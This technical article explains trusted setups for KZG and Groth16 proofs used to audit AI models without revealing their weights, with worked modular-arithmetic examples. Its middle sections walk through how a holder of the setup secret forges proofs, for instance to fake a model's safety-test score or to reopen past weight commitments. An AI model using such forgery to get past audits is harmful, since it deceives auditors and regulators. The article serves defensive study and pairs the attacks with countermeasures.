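# Trusted setups for cryptographic proofs about AI models

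## What a trusted setup is and why some proofs about models need one

A trusted setup is a procedure that generates the public parameters of a cryptographic proof system from secret random numbers. Whoever runs it must destroy these numbers afterwards, because anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs that look exactly like genuine ones. Cryptographers call these numbers the setup secret, the trapdoor or toxic waste.

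Most setups so far have served blockchains. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, lists more than 40 setups. But the proof systems that use them are general, and researchers now apply these systems to statements about AI models, such as that a particular model gave a particular answer or reached a particular score on a test. These proofs are succinct proofs, or SNARKs, which are short and take far less work to check than redoing the computation would. Some SNARKs need no trusted setup, but those with the smallest proofs do.

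### An audit of a model that the auditor cannot see

An auditor may want to check a developer's claim that a new language model scores well on a safety test, but the developer may not want to hand over the weights, the numbers set in training that amount to the model itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for this situation. The developer is the prover, who makes the proof, and the auditor is the verifier, who checks it.

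The auditor first decides what to measure and which values count as a pass. The developer then translates the model's architecture and the chosen measure into a circuit, and sends the auditor a commitment to the weights, which is a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor picks the test sequences only after receiving the commitment, because a developer who saw them earlier could tune the weights to them before committing. The developer runs the model on these sequences and sends back the score with a proof that the committed weights produce it.

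A circuit is the whole computation written as additions and multiplications over a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where results wrap round and division by any nonzero number works. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) writes the statement as C(x, w) = y, where x is the inputs both sides know, w is the prover's private values (the witness) and y is the public result. In the audit, x includes the test sequences, w is the weights and y is the score. Neural networks have to be adapted to this form. Their weights are fractions, so Liang and colleagues scale and round them to integers, and the proof covers only that rounded copy of the model. No short run of additions and multiplications reproduces functions such as the exponential, so the prover shows that each input and output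 appear together in a public table.

The proof is useful because it has two properties, soundness and zero knowledge. Soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. As Liang and colleagues explain, this means the developer cannot swap in other weights, alter the architecture or the measure, or claim a score that the committed weights do not reach. Zero knowledge protects the prover by ensuring that the auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing more about the weights or the model's internal values. A leaked setup secret destroys soundness, which harms the auditor, who may never find out.

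Proof times are no longer absurdly long. In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, while verification took less than half a second. The benchmarks timed the main operations of a Transformer separately, on sequences of 512 tokens, so they don't measure how long a complete audit would take.

In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a proof of a test score "verifiable testing", as distinct from verifiable inference, which concerns a single answer, and verifiable training, which concerns how the weights were produced. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of verifiable testing in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They made a separate proof for each test item and then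 packaged the results. What the auditor learns depends on the exact statement being proved. If the developer only bundles the proofs, the auditor sees every output of the model on the test set. To reveal only the final score, the developer needs another circuit that checks the individual proofs and adds up the results. In both cases, the circuit reveals the general type of architecture.

### Numbers that anyone can add and no one can read

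In many SNARKs, the prover encodes a large computation as a polynomial and evaluates it at a single secret point. Elliptic curves let the prover calculate with this point even though nobody can see it.

For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding together *a* copies of a fixed point G gives the point *a*G, which cryptographers often write as [a]. Anyone who knows *a* can compute [a] quickly, even when *a* has 77 digits. Finding *a* from [a] is the discrete logarithm problem, and on well-chosen curves no one knows a practical way to solve it with an ordinary computer.

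The point [a] therefore hides the number *a* while still allowing some arithmetic on it. Given [a] and [b], anyone can add the points to get [a + b], or add three copies of [a] to get [3a], without learning *a* or *b*. But no one knows how to compute [ab] from [a] and [b].

A pairing partly makes up for this. It is a function e that takes two points and returns a value that depends only on the product of the two hidden numbers. To test whether ab = c, a verifier compares e([a], [b]) with e([c], G). If the two agree, the hidden numbers satisfy the equation. The output of a pairing is not a point on the curve, and nobody can feed it into the pairing again, so the verifier can check one multiplication deep and no further. (Practical curves have two groups of points, and the pairing takes one point from each. The algebra stays the same.)

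### Powers of tau

A polynomial f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … is a sum of known coefficients times powers of x. Suppose someone picks a secret number τ (tau) and publishes the points

G, [τ], [τ²], [τ³], …, [τᵈ].

Anyone can now compute [f(τ)] for any polynomial f of degree up to d, without learning τ, by multiplying each point by the matching coefficient and adding the results. RareSkills' *Trusted Setup* gives the example 4x² + 7x + 8, whose hidden value at τ is 4[τ²] + 7[τ] + 8G. The published list of points is a structured reference string (SRS), and this form of it is called "powers of tau".

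In a powers-of-tau setup, somebody has to know the secret number τ, or at least a share of it, while the points are being calculated. The points must hide successive powers of the same number, or their combinations would not be values of a polynomial at a common point. No one can multiply sealed numbers and get a sealed number back, so no one can compute [τ²] from [τ] alone. Some other cryptographic schemes need only a few unrelated points, which anyone can derive from a public constant with a hash function, a function that scrambles its input unpredictably. Nobody then knows the numbers behind those points.

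Nobody can be allowed to know τ after the setup. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. For a degree of a billion and a field of about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, the chance that they agree at a random τ is below 2⁻²²⁰, so the single value [f(τ)] can stand for the whole polynomial. This holds only if the prover doesn't know τ, because someone who does can construct a second polynomial with the same value there.

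A pairing also lets anyone check that a published list has the right form, by testing for each i whether

e([τ], [τⁱ]) = e(G, [τⁱ⁺¹]).

No comparable test can show that τ has been erased. Wang and colleagues note that digital data can always be copied, so nobody can prove in general that a secret is gone. Practical setups therefore have several people generate τ jointly, so that all of them would have to collude to reconstruct it.

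### The KZG commitment

The best-known use of powers of tau is KZG, a polynomial commitment scheme that Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced in 2010 in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*. KZG lets a prover commit to a polynomial f with one point, and later convince a verifier that f(z) = y for some chosen z with one more point. The paper's notation differs slightly from later practice, with the secret written as α and the group operation as multiplication.

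The commitment is F = [f(τ)], which the prover computes from the SRS as above.

The opening proof uses a fact from school algebra: f(z) = y exactly when x − z divides f(x) − y without remainder. If the claim is true, the quotient q(x) = (f(x) − y)/(x − z) is a polynomial, and the prover can evaluate it from the SRS as well. The proof is the point

W = [q(τ)] = [(f(τ) − y)/(τ − z)].

The verifier then checks that the quotient times the divisor gives back f(τ) − y, which is one multiplication among hidden numbers and so within reach of a pairing:

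e(W, [τ] − [z]) = e(F − [y], G).

The verifier needs only G and [τ] from the SRS, and does the same amount of work whether the polynomial has ten coefficients or a hundred million.

For example, if all arithmetic is modulo 101 and τ = 5, the SRS for polynomials of degree two is G, 5G and 25G. The multipliers are shown here for illustration, but nobody could read them in a real SRS.

1. The prover commits to f(x) = x² + 3x + 2 by computing 25G + 3·5G + 2G = 42G. Indeed f(5) = 42.
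2. The verifier asks for the value at z = 2. The prover answers y = 12.
3. The prover divides f(x) − 12 = x² + 3x − 10 by x − 2. The quotient is x + 5, so the proof is 5G + 5G = 10G.
4. The verifier computes τ − z, hidden in 5G − 2G = 3G, and f(τ) − y, hidden in 42G − 12G = 30G. The pairing confirms that 10 × 3 = 30.

Had the prover claimed 13 instead of 12, the division in step 3 would have left a remainder. There would be no polynomial quotient, and hence no combination of SRS points for the prover to compute. (With only 101 possible values anyone could find τ by trial, which is why real fields are so large.)

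Kate and colleagues derive the guarantee from the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that no one given the powers of tau can feasibly produce a number c together with the point [1/(τ + c)]. Suppose a prover could open one commitment at the same z to two different values, y with proof W and y′ with proof W′. Both pass the check, so subtracting one equation from the other shows that the number hidden in W − W′, multiplied by τ − z, equals y′ − y. The prover could then divide W − W′ by the known number y′ − y to get [1/(τ − z)], which the assumption rules out, with c = −z. The assumption doesn't cover a prover who knows τ and can therefore compute that point easily.

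The basic KZG commitment does not fully hide the polynomial. It contains no randomness, so anyone who guesses the polynomial can recompute the commitment and confirm the guess. For model weights, this narrow leak would let an auditor test whether a supposedly new model is a copy of one with published weights. Kate and colleagues also give a version that mixes in a random polynomial and hides the original polynomial completely.

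To build a proof about a model from polynomial commitments, the prover gives each multiplication in the circuit its own value of x and constructs three polynomials, l, r and o, which equal the left input, right input and output of that multiplication at that x. All the multiplications are correct exactly when l(x)·r(x) − o(x) is zero at every one of those values, or equivalently, when it equals h(x)·t(x) for some polynomial h, where t is a fixed polynomial that is zero at those values. The prover commits to l, r, o and h. The verifier picks a random z, asks for the four openings at z, and checks the equation there with ordinary arithmetic. If the polynomials don't satisfy the equation, the check fails at nearly every z. Similar checks ensure that the output of one step is the input of the next. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages replaces the verifier's random choice, so the proof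 becomes a single message that anyone can check later. The whole proof relies on the KZG openings, so a prover who can fake an opening can fake the proof.

### Three kinds of setup

Proof systems differ in whether they need a secret and in how often they need a new one.

- A circuit-specific setup produces parameters for one circuit only. Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, works this way. If the developer adds a layer to the model or the auditor changes the scoring rule, the circuit changes and someone has to run a new setup with new secrets.
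- A universal setup produces one SRS that serves every circuit up to a fixed size. PLONK, a proof system of 2019 that can use KZG commitments, is an example. Each circuit still needs its own verification key, the few public values against which a verifier checks proofs, but anyone can derive that key from the SRS without a secret. The SRS of PLONK is also updatable. As alinush, in *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments*, explains, anyone can pick a random number Δ and multiply each point [τⁱ] by Δⁱ, which turns the secret into τΔ. An auditor who distrusts an existing SRS can thus add a secret of their own instead of starting again.
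- A transparent proof system has no setup secret. Systems that use the commitment scheme FRI belong here, since their only public parameter is an ordinary hash function.

Transparent systems are better on security alone, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but trusted setups still interest them because of their efficiency. In their account, systems with a circuit-specific setup have the smallest proofs and the fastest proving and verification. A KZG opening is one point whatever the degree of the polynomial, while a FRI opening grows with the square of the degree's logarithm. A complete Groth16 proof consists of three points, which take up 192 bytes on the common curve BLS12-381. It is far from obvious that an auditor of AI models needs proofs that small, since an auditor checks only a handful on their own machine, while a blockchain has to store every proof and have thousands of computers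 check it.

### What a Groth16 verifier checks

Groth16 compresses the whole argument into one equation, and the equation shows why the setup belongs to a single circuit. Number the values in the circuit a₀, a₁, a₂, … and let the first few, up to aₖ, be public. The circuit fixes three polynomials for each value, uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ, which record where that value enters a multiplication as left input, as right input and as output. As before, the circuit holds exactly when

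(Σ aᵢuᵢ(x)) · (Σ aᵢvᵢ(x)) = Σ aᵢwᵢ(x) + h(x)·t(x).

The setup uses five secrets: τ, at which all these polynomials take their values, and four more numbers, α, β, γ and δ. The proof consists of the points A, B and C. The verifier accepts if

e(A, B) = e([α], [β]) · e(P, [γ]) · e(C, [δ]),

where P is a point that the verifier computes from the public values:

P = Σ aᵢ · [(βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ))/γ], summed over i = 0, …, k.

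Multiplying outputs of the pairing adds the products hidden inside them, so the equation tests whether the one product on the left equals the sum of the three on the right.

- A and B carry the left and right inputs. An honest prover puts α + Σ aᵢuᵢ(τ) into A and β + Σ aᵢvᵢ(τ) into B, so that their product contains the left side of the circuit equation.
- The term e([α], [β]) is the same for every proof. It forces the prover to build A and B around α and β. Their product then contains cross terms, in which β multiplies the left inputs and α the right inputs, and the prover has to match these elsewhere.
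- P ties the proof to the public statement. In the audit this would be the commitment to the weights, the test data (or a hash of them, to keep the list short) and the score. The verifier computes P, so the prover has no say in it.
- C carries the private values, such as the weights, and the quotient h that shows every multiplication to be correct. For each private value the SRS offers uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ only in one bundle, (βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ))/δ. The prover therefore cannot use one number for a weight where it enters on the left and a different number where it enters on the right.
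- Dividing the public bundles by γ and the private ones by δ keeps them apart, so that a prover cannot quietly correct a public value from inside C.

Suppose a circuit has one multiplication, so the polynomials are constants and τ drops out. The prover claims to know two numbers whose product is 12, and the numbers are 3 and 4. Let α = 7, β = 11, γ = 3 and δ = 2, again modulo 101. Then A hides 7 + 3 = 10, B hides 11 + 4 = 15, and P hides 12/3 = 4. C hides (3·11 + 4·7)/2 = 61/2, which is 81 modulo 101 because 2 × 81 = 162 = 61 + 101. The left side is 10 × 15 = 150, and the right side is 7·11 + 4·3 + 81·2 = 251. Both leave 49 after division by 101, so the proof passes. If the verifier uses 13 as the public value instead of 12, the right side becomes 50 modulo 101 and the same proof fails.

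A real prover also adds random multiples of δ to A and B and adjusts C to match. This masking makes the proof zero-knowledge. Without it, someone who guessed the private values could recompute the proof and confirm the guess.

The verification key contains [α], [β], [γ], [δ] and one point for each public value. The points for public values, like the private bundles in the prover's part of the SRS, combine the secrets with the circuit's polynomials, so they work only for that circuit.

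A sound setup does not guarantee that the developer deploys the committed model. To check this, South and colleagues require a further proof for an answer from the deployed model, tied to the same hash of the weights. A sound setup also does not guarantee that the test data are trustworthy, because the proof is equally valid if the test is too easy, has wrong labels or reached the developer before the commitment.

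## What someone who keeps the setup secret can do

Someone who knows the setup secret can forge proofs without solving any hard mathematical problem. The verifier's check requires a point that an ordinary prover can compute only if the claim is true, but someone with the secret can compute it even when the claim is false.

### Forging a KZG opening

A KZG verifier accepts the claim f(z) = y if the proof W satisfies

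e(W, [τ] − [z]) = e(F − [y], G).

An honest prover finds W by dividing polynomials, which works only for the true value of y. A forger who knows τ can ignore the polynomial. They choose any y they like, compute the ordinary number 1/(τ − z), and multiply the point F − [y] by it:

W = (1/(τ − z)) · (F − [y]).

The hidden number in W times τ − z then equals the hidden number in F − [y], so the pairings agree.

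In the example modulo 101, τ was 5, the commitment to x² + 3x + 2 was 42G, and the true value at z = 2 was 12. If the forger claims 99 instead, the hidden value on the right side of the check is 42 − 99 = −57, or 44 modulo 101. The forger has to divide this by τ − z = 3, which is the same as multiplying by 34, since 3 × 34 = 102. This gives 44 × 34 = 1496, or 82 modulo 101, so the forged proof is 82G. The verifier's pairing compares 82 × 3 = 246 with 44. These are equal modulo 101, so the check passes.

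This calculation used the commitment F but not the polynomial inside it, so the forger can also open commitments that other people made.

A forger who made the commitment can also replace the whole polynomial. They choose every coefficient but one, then set the last so that the value at τ stays the same. Say they want 7x² + 20x + c. At τ = 5, the first two terms add up to 275, which is 73 modulo 101, so c must be 42 − 73, which is 70 modulo 101. The polynomial 7x² + 20x + 70 also has the commitment 42G, so the forger can answer every question about it by the honest method, and the answers will never contradict each other.

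A forger who can fake openings can fake a complete proof. They send four arbitrary points as the commitments to the circuit polynomials l, r, o and h, and wait for the verifier's z. They then pick three of the values at z freely, solve l(z)·r(z) − o(z) = h(z)·t(z) for the fourth, and fake all four openings. Deriving z from a hash doesn't prevent this, because the forger can compute the hash after fixing the commitments and then choose the values. This is why Wang and colleagues say that knowing τ breaks the soundness of every SNARK built on KZG.

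### Forging a Groth16 proof

A Groth16 forger solves the verification equation for C. Let r, s, p and c be the numbers hidden in A, B, P and C. The verifier checks that

rs = αβ + pγ + cδ.

P depends only on the public statement, so p is fixed. The forger picks r and s at random and computes

c = (rs − αβ − pγ)/δ.

This formula does not use the private values, so it works even when no private values could make the statement true.

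The small example had α = 7, β = 11, γ = 3 and δ = 2, and the prover claimed to know two numbers with a given product. Let the public product be 13, so that pγ = 13, and let the forger pick r = 20 and s = 30. Then rs = 600, which is 95 modulo 101, and c = (95 − 77 − 13)/2 = 5/2, which is 53. The verifier finds 95 on the left and 77 + 13 + 53·2 = 196 on the right, which also leaves 95. (The number 13 does have factors, 1 and 13, but the forger never used them. The circuit is too small to have false statements.)

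### The secret of either phase is enough

Practical Groth16 setups produce the secrets in two phases. Phase 1 produces the powers of τ, along with α and β, and its output can be reused for many circuits. Phase 2 produces δ for one circuit. The remaining number, γ, does not have to be secret. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* shows that in the code of snarkjs, a widely used tool for such setups, [γ] is the generator G and contributions to phase 2 change only δ.

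Someone who knows only δ can copy A = [α] and B = [β] from the verification key. Their product cancels the term αβ, and what remains is 0 = pγ + cδ. The forger solves this with

C = −(γ/δ) · P.

In the small example, C hides −13/2, which is 44 modulo 101. The left side is 7 × 11 = 77, and the right side is 77 + 13 + 44·2 = 178, which is also 77 modulo 101. zkSecurity did the same forgery on a setup with no phase 2 contribution, where δ still equalled γ and anyone could use C = −P. They produced a proof that they knew two factors of 999 without using any factors, and the standard verifier accepted it.

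Someone who knows only the phase 1 secrets can still forge a proof without knowing δ. For each private value, the SRS contains a point that hides (βuᵢ(τ) + αvᵢ(τ) + wᵢ(τ))/δ. The forger can calculate the numerator, divide the point by it to get [1/δ], and multiply the result by rs − αβ − pγ to get C. In the example, the SRS contains [11/2] = 56G for the left factor. Dividing by β = 11 gives 51G, since 51 is 1/2 modulo 101. Multiplying by 5 gives 53G, the same forged C as before.

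In a circuit of realistic size, even τ alone is enough. The forger fills the circuit with invented private values and builds A and B from them in the usual way, so that the cross terms with α and β match. The only thing wrong is that

e = (Σ aᵢuᵢ(τ)) · (Σ aᵢvᵢ(τ)) − Σ aᵢwᵢ(τ)

does not come from any polynomial multiple of t. An honest prover would be stuck here. But the SRS also contains the point [t(τ)/δ], which provers need for the quotient h, and a forger who knows τ can multiply it by e/t(τ) to get the missing [e/δ].

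Each phase of the setup needs at least one participant who erases their share, though it may be the same person in both. If a thousand strangers contribute to phase 1 and the developer then runs phase 2 alone, the developer knows its secret, δ, and can forge any proof for that circuit.

### What this means for an audit

In an audit, a developer who knows the secret can put any score in the public statement and attach a proof that passes verification. They don't have to run the model on the test, and choosing the test sequences after the commitment no longer protects the auditor.

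A developer who keeps the setup secret can also forge proofs about single answers. The developer could serve a cheaper model, or have a person edit the answer, and still produce a valid proof that the audited model produced it. South and colleagues link the audit to the deployed model through a common hash of the weights. That link fails here too, because the developer can write the audited model's hash into the public statement.

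Someone with the secret can also forge proofs to use against a developer. Besides the secret, the forger needs only public information about the model, so a rival or an intruder could "prove" that the developer's committed model gave a dangerous answer or failed a test. Developers can guard against this by signing their real proofs and telling everyone to disregard unsigned ones.

The leak also affects commitments made before it. Suppose a developer published a KZG commitment to a model's weights in January and learned τ in June. Using the method above, they could then present different weights that fit the January commitment, for example to deny that they ever had a model with some dangerous ability. The one balancing coefficient would look odd to anyone who read all the weights, but the developer could put it in an unused slot, and nobody reads the weights in a zero-knowledge audit.

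Publishing a hash of the weights alongside the commitment in January limits this. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 has no setup secret, and nobody knows how to find a second set of weights with the same hash. If the auditor later sees the weights, they can hash them and compare the result with the published hash. The hash should cover the rounded integers that the circuit uses, in an agreed order, and include a random number so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about the weights.

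But the hash helps only if the auditor makes the comparison outside the compromised proof system. A proof under the leaked SRS that the committed weights have this hash is as easy to forge as any other. An auditor who can't access the weights needs a new proof under a fresh setup or a transparent system.

### Why a forged proof looks real

For any commitment F, point z and claimed value y, only one W passes the KZG check. If the claim is true, the forger's formula therefore gives the honest proof. For the true value 12, it gives (42 − 12)/3 = 10, so W is 10G, the same point the honest prover found by division. If the claim is false, W is still a point on the curve, and a verifier cannot tell from it how the forger computed it.

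In an honest Groth16 proof, random masking makes A and B uniformly random points, and the verification equation then allows only one C. A forger who knows δ can mask A and B in the same way by picking r and s at random, and again only one C fits, so the forged proof has the same distribution as an honest one. Without the masking, A and B would be copies of [α] and [β] from the verification key, which would be conspicuous.

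Forged proofs resemble real ones by design. Cryptographers define zero knowledge by requiring a simulator, a procedure that uses the setup secret to make convincing proofs without the private values, such as a model's weights. If a simulator can produce the same proofs without the weights, the proofs can't reveal them. Someone who kept the setup secret can forge a proof by running the simulator on a false statement.

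An investigator therefore has to look for evidence outside the proof, such as a rerun of the model or a contradiction between two proofs. If someone opens the commitment 42G at z = 2 to both 12 and 99, the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption implies that somebody knew τ, so the two openings are good evidence of a leak. A careful forger would avoid opening the same commitment to two different values at the same point.

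### What a leak does to old proofs and commitments

If the setup secret leaks, an old proof still passes its check, but passing no longer shows that the proof is genuine, because anyone with the secret could have forged it after the leak and backdated it.

A reliable timestamp can restore a proof's value after someone learns the setup secret. Suppose a developer put a hash of the proof in a public log in March, and nobody knew the secret until June. Whoever made the proof did so without the secret, so the soundness guarantee still applies. Similarly, if someone one day built a quantum computer large enough to calculate τ from the published point [τ], proofs timestamped before then would remain good evidence.

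A timestamp on an old proof is good evidence only if nobody knew the secret at that time, which is hard to show. The date people discover a leak is only the latest date by which somebody had the secret. If a participant kept it from the start, a timestamp doesn't protect against forgeries by that participant or their friends. An auditor who wants to rely on old proofs therefore needs to know how the leak happened as well as when people discovered it.

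A leak of the setup secret weakens old commitments more than old proofs. A timestamp can show that a commitment existed before the leak, but the developer could use the secret to open it afterward to any value. An opening or proof timestamped before the leak is still valid evidence, as is a hash of the weights published when the commitment was made.

A leak of the setup secrets lets people lie to the auditor, but old proofs stay private if the SRS was well formed. Even someone who has all five secrets learns nothing about the developer's weights from a masked Groth16 proof, because its A and B are random and its C follows from them.

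### Can a malicious setup expose the weights?

The person running the setup can expose the developer's private data by publishing parameters of the wrong form. Suppose the auditor runs the setup and replaces the points that hide δ in the prover's part of the SRS with zero. The developer's masking then adds random multiples of zero, so it has no effect. In the small example, A would be 10G, and an auditor who chose α = 7 could subtract 7G, get 3G, and find the developer's private number by trial. This change would also make the proof fail, so the developer would notice on running the verifier. More careful manipulations might go undetected.

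*NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) shows which guarantees can survive a malicious setup. (NIZK stands for non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, and CRS for common reference string, a broader term that includes the SRS.) The paper's motivating case was Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and that became both an American and an international standard. The agency also chose the generator's two public points, P and Q. Anyone who knew the number s for which P = sQ could predict the generator's output.

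Bellare and colleagues define two stronger properties. Subversion soundness means that even the person who made the parameters can't prove a false statement. Subversion zero knowledge means that even that person learns nothing from a proof except that its statement is true. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A prover can achieve the first by handing over the model's weights, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the setup, and the second by sending an empty message.

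Their impossibility result is that no such proof system can combine subversion soundness with even ordinary zero knowledge, except for statements that the verifier could decide without help. The argument turns the simulator against the system:

1. Because the system is zero-knowledge, there is a simulator that makes its own parameters and then a proof of a given statement, without the private values.
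2. If the statement is true, the verifier accepts this proof. Otherwise the verifier's own decision would distinguish simulated proofs from real ones.
3. If the statement is false, the verifier rejects it. Otherwise the simulator would be someone who made the parameters and proved a falsehood, which subversion soundness rules out.
4. So anyone can find out whether the statement is true by running the simulator and then the verifier. They never needed a prover.

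If an audit's proof must be zero-knowledge, therefore, no redesign of the SRS will protect an auditor who did not help make it and trusts nobody who did. The theorem does not apply to transparent systems, because they rely on an idealised hash function instead of a reference string.

The prover's privacy is easier to preserve. Bellare and colleagues construct a system with ordinary soundness and subversion zero knowledge, using a strong assumption about what someone must know to produce certain combinations of points. They also show that subversion soundness can coexist with a weaker kind of privacy called witness indistinguishability, which means a verifier can't tell which of several valid sets of private values the prover used. This offers little protection if only one set is valid.

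### How a developer can check the parameters

Fuchsbauer (2018), in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, proved that Groth16 has subversion zero knowledge as it stands, provided the prover checks the SRS before using it. The prover confirms that α, β, γ, δ and t(τ) are not zero and that the powers of τ form a proper sequence. For each private value, the prover then takes the published bundle Kᵢ and tests whether

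e(Kᵢ, [δ]) = e([uᵢ(τ)], [β]) · e([α], [vᵢ(τ)]) · e([wᵢ(τ)], G).

The prover can compute [uᵢ(τ)], [vᵢ(τ)] and [wᵢ(τ)] from the powers of τ and the circuit. It can use similar equations to check the bundles for public values and the points for the quotient h. If all the equations hold, some honest choice of secrets would have produced the same SRS, and the masking works. The zeroed δ in the example above would fail at the first step. Fuchsbauer says the check takes a lot of computation, and the work grows with the circuit, but a developer has to do it only once for each SRS.

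In ordinary zero knowledge, the simulator makes the SRS and so knows its secret. When a hostile party makes the SRS, the simulator has to get the secret from that party. Fuchsbauer therefore assumes that nobody can produce a base point together with its multiples by τ and τ² without knowing τ, so that some procedure could extract τ from the workings of whoever made the SRS. He applies this assumption twice, to obtain τ and δ, and shows that these are enough to simulate proofs. α can't be extracted this way, because a malicious party can pick a random point to serve as [α] without knowing α itself. Witness indistinguishability holds for a checked SRS even without the assumption.

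The paper covers Groth16 and four older systems. It does not cover PLONK, which came later, so a developer who uses PLONK with someone else's SRS needs a separate argument for privacy. It also does not cover a KZG commitment to the weights that sits outside the Groth16 proof. The developer can avoid this second problem by instead committing to the weights with a hash that includes a random number and is computed inside the circuit.

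### One auditor and one developer

These results allow a simple arrangement when only two parties are involved. They agree on the circuit, and the auditor generates the entire SRS alone. The developer checks the SRS, commits to the weights and makes the proofs. The developer can't forge a proof because only the auditor knows the secret, and a proof forged by the auditor would fool only the auditor. The developer doesn't need to know whether the auditor erased the secret, since the check protects the weights either way.

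The auditor must keep the secret from the developer for as long as new proofs matter, and the safest way to do that is to erase it immediately. If the secret leaks, the auditor is the one harmed.

Bitcoin users have tried this division of roles in zero-knowledge contingent payments, where a buyer pays for information such as the solution to a Sudoku. The seller first proves that an encrypted file contains the solution, and the buyer makes the parameters for the proof so that the seller can't cheat. But as Fuchsbauer recounts, Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo showed in 2017 that in the reference software a buyer could choose malicious parameters and learn something about the solution from the proof before paying. That software used an older proof system whose parameters the seller could not fully check. Fuchsbauer found that adding four points to the parameters makes the check possible.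 A developer who accepts an auditor's SRS without checking it likewise risks revealing something about the model's weights through the proof.

A proof can't convince a third party if the auditor holds the setup's secret. Suppose the auditor gives a regulator a proof that a model earned a good safety score. The regulator knows that the auditor could have forged the proof alone or given the developer the secret, so the proof is no more convincing than a signed letter from the auditor. An auditor who wanted to harm the developer could also forge a proof of a terrible score.

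Some developers may like this, because a leaked proof of an embarrassing result would convince nobody else. If the proofs need to convince a regulator, it can add its own secret to each phase of the setup before anyone makes the proofs, then erase that secret. The regulator then no longer has to trust how the auditor handles the setup secret. Anyone else who wants the same assurance also has to contribute or trust someone who did, which is harder to arrange among many rivals.

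## Which proofs about AI models need a setup, and how large it must be

Most systems for proving statements about AI models are built from interchangeable parts, and usually only one part can need a setup secret. Systems built on Groth16 always need one. In almost all others, whether a secret is needed depends on the polynomial commitment scheme. KZG needs an SRS, while FRI and Hyrax do not. Hyrax needs only unrelated curve points, which come from a hash. Two builds of the same software can differ in whether they need a setup, so a system's name isn't always enough to tell.

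### Where the commitment scheme comes in

Many newer systems use GKR, a protocol that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed for computations arranged in layers. Peng and colleagues note that neural networks naturally have this structure. The verifier works backwards from the output. It treats the numbers in each layer as values of a polynomial and asks the prover for that polynomial's value at a random point. A subprotocol called sum-check then turns the prover's claim about that value into a claim about the layer before it, again at a random point.

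Sum-check verifies a claim about the total of a polynomial in v variables when every variable runs over 0 and 1. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial g in one variable, which gives the sum with that variable left open. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the value carried over from the previous round, then fixes the variable at a random number. After v rounds, the verifier only has to check one evaluation of the original polynomial instead of a sum of 2ᵛ terms.

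None of this involves secret parameters. At the end, however, the verifier must check the claimed value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the weights. It doesn't have the weights, so the prover must open a commitment to them. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this last step as an interface with three operations (commit, open and verify) that KZG, an inner-product scheme or a hash-based scheme could provide. The paper's implementation uses a version of KZG, so it needs an SRS.

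*Bionetta* (Zakharov, Kurbatov et al., 2025) lists zkCNN, an early system for image classifiers, and the more recent zkGPT as GKR with Hyrax, which needs no setup secret. zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, also uses Hyrax. The drawback of Hyrax is that proof size and the verifier's work grow with the square root of the circuit size. DeepProve is also a GKR-style system, but *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) runs DeepProve's code with HyperKZG, a KZG-type scheme that needs an SRS. zkPyTorch and Kaizen, which proves training instead of inference, use GKR as well. Someone choosing either should check which commitment scheme the build uses.

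EZKL, an open-source tool used as a baseline in many later papers, uses Halo2, a proof system of the PLONK family. The standard workflow in EZKL's documentation has the user supply a setup file called `kzg.srs`, so an ordinary EZKL proof relies on a setup. Zakharov and colleagues label EZKL transparent because Halo2 can also work with an inner-product commitment, which needs no trusted setup.

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) also uses KZG, with an SRS it describes as coming from a powers-of-tau ceremony. ZKTorch compiles a model into small operations, proves each one separately, and folds the proofs together by adding them with random multipliers, so that one check covers them all.

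Some systems need two setups. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves the scores of reward models, which rate answers during a chatbot's training. Its main proof uses KZG, and a small Groth16 proof on top lets a blockchain contract check a few facts about the main proof with little computation. Someone who knew the KZG secret could deceive an auditor who checks the main proof, while someone who knew only the secret from phase 2 of the Groth16 setup could deceive the contract but not the auditor.

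| System | Commitment scheme | Setup | Largest model measured | Proof size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN (2021) | Hyrax | none | VGG11-mini | 42.6 KB | 4.1 s |
| EZKL | KZG | universal | ResNet18 | 180 KB | 6,840 s |
| Bionetta (2025) | none (Groth16-type proof) | circuit-specific | ResNet18 | 0.88 KB | 14.1 s |
| ZKTorch (2025) | KZG | universal | all models in the MLPerf Edge v4.1 suite | at least 3 times smaller than zkCNN's | up to 6 times faster than a general-purpose system |
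| DeepProve code, all chunks (2026) | HyperKZG | universal | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 26 MiB | 1,256 s |
| DeepProve code, 5 of 163 chunks (2026) | HyperKZG | universal | Llama-2-70B | 4.3 MiB | 1,259 s |
| VRMaaS (2026) | KZG, with a Groth16 wrapper | universal and circuit-specific | reward model, 8 billion parameters | 164 bytes for the wrapper alone | 206 s |

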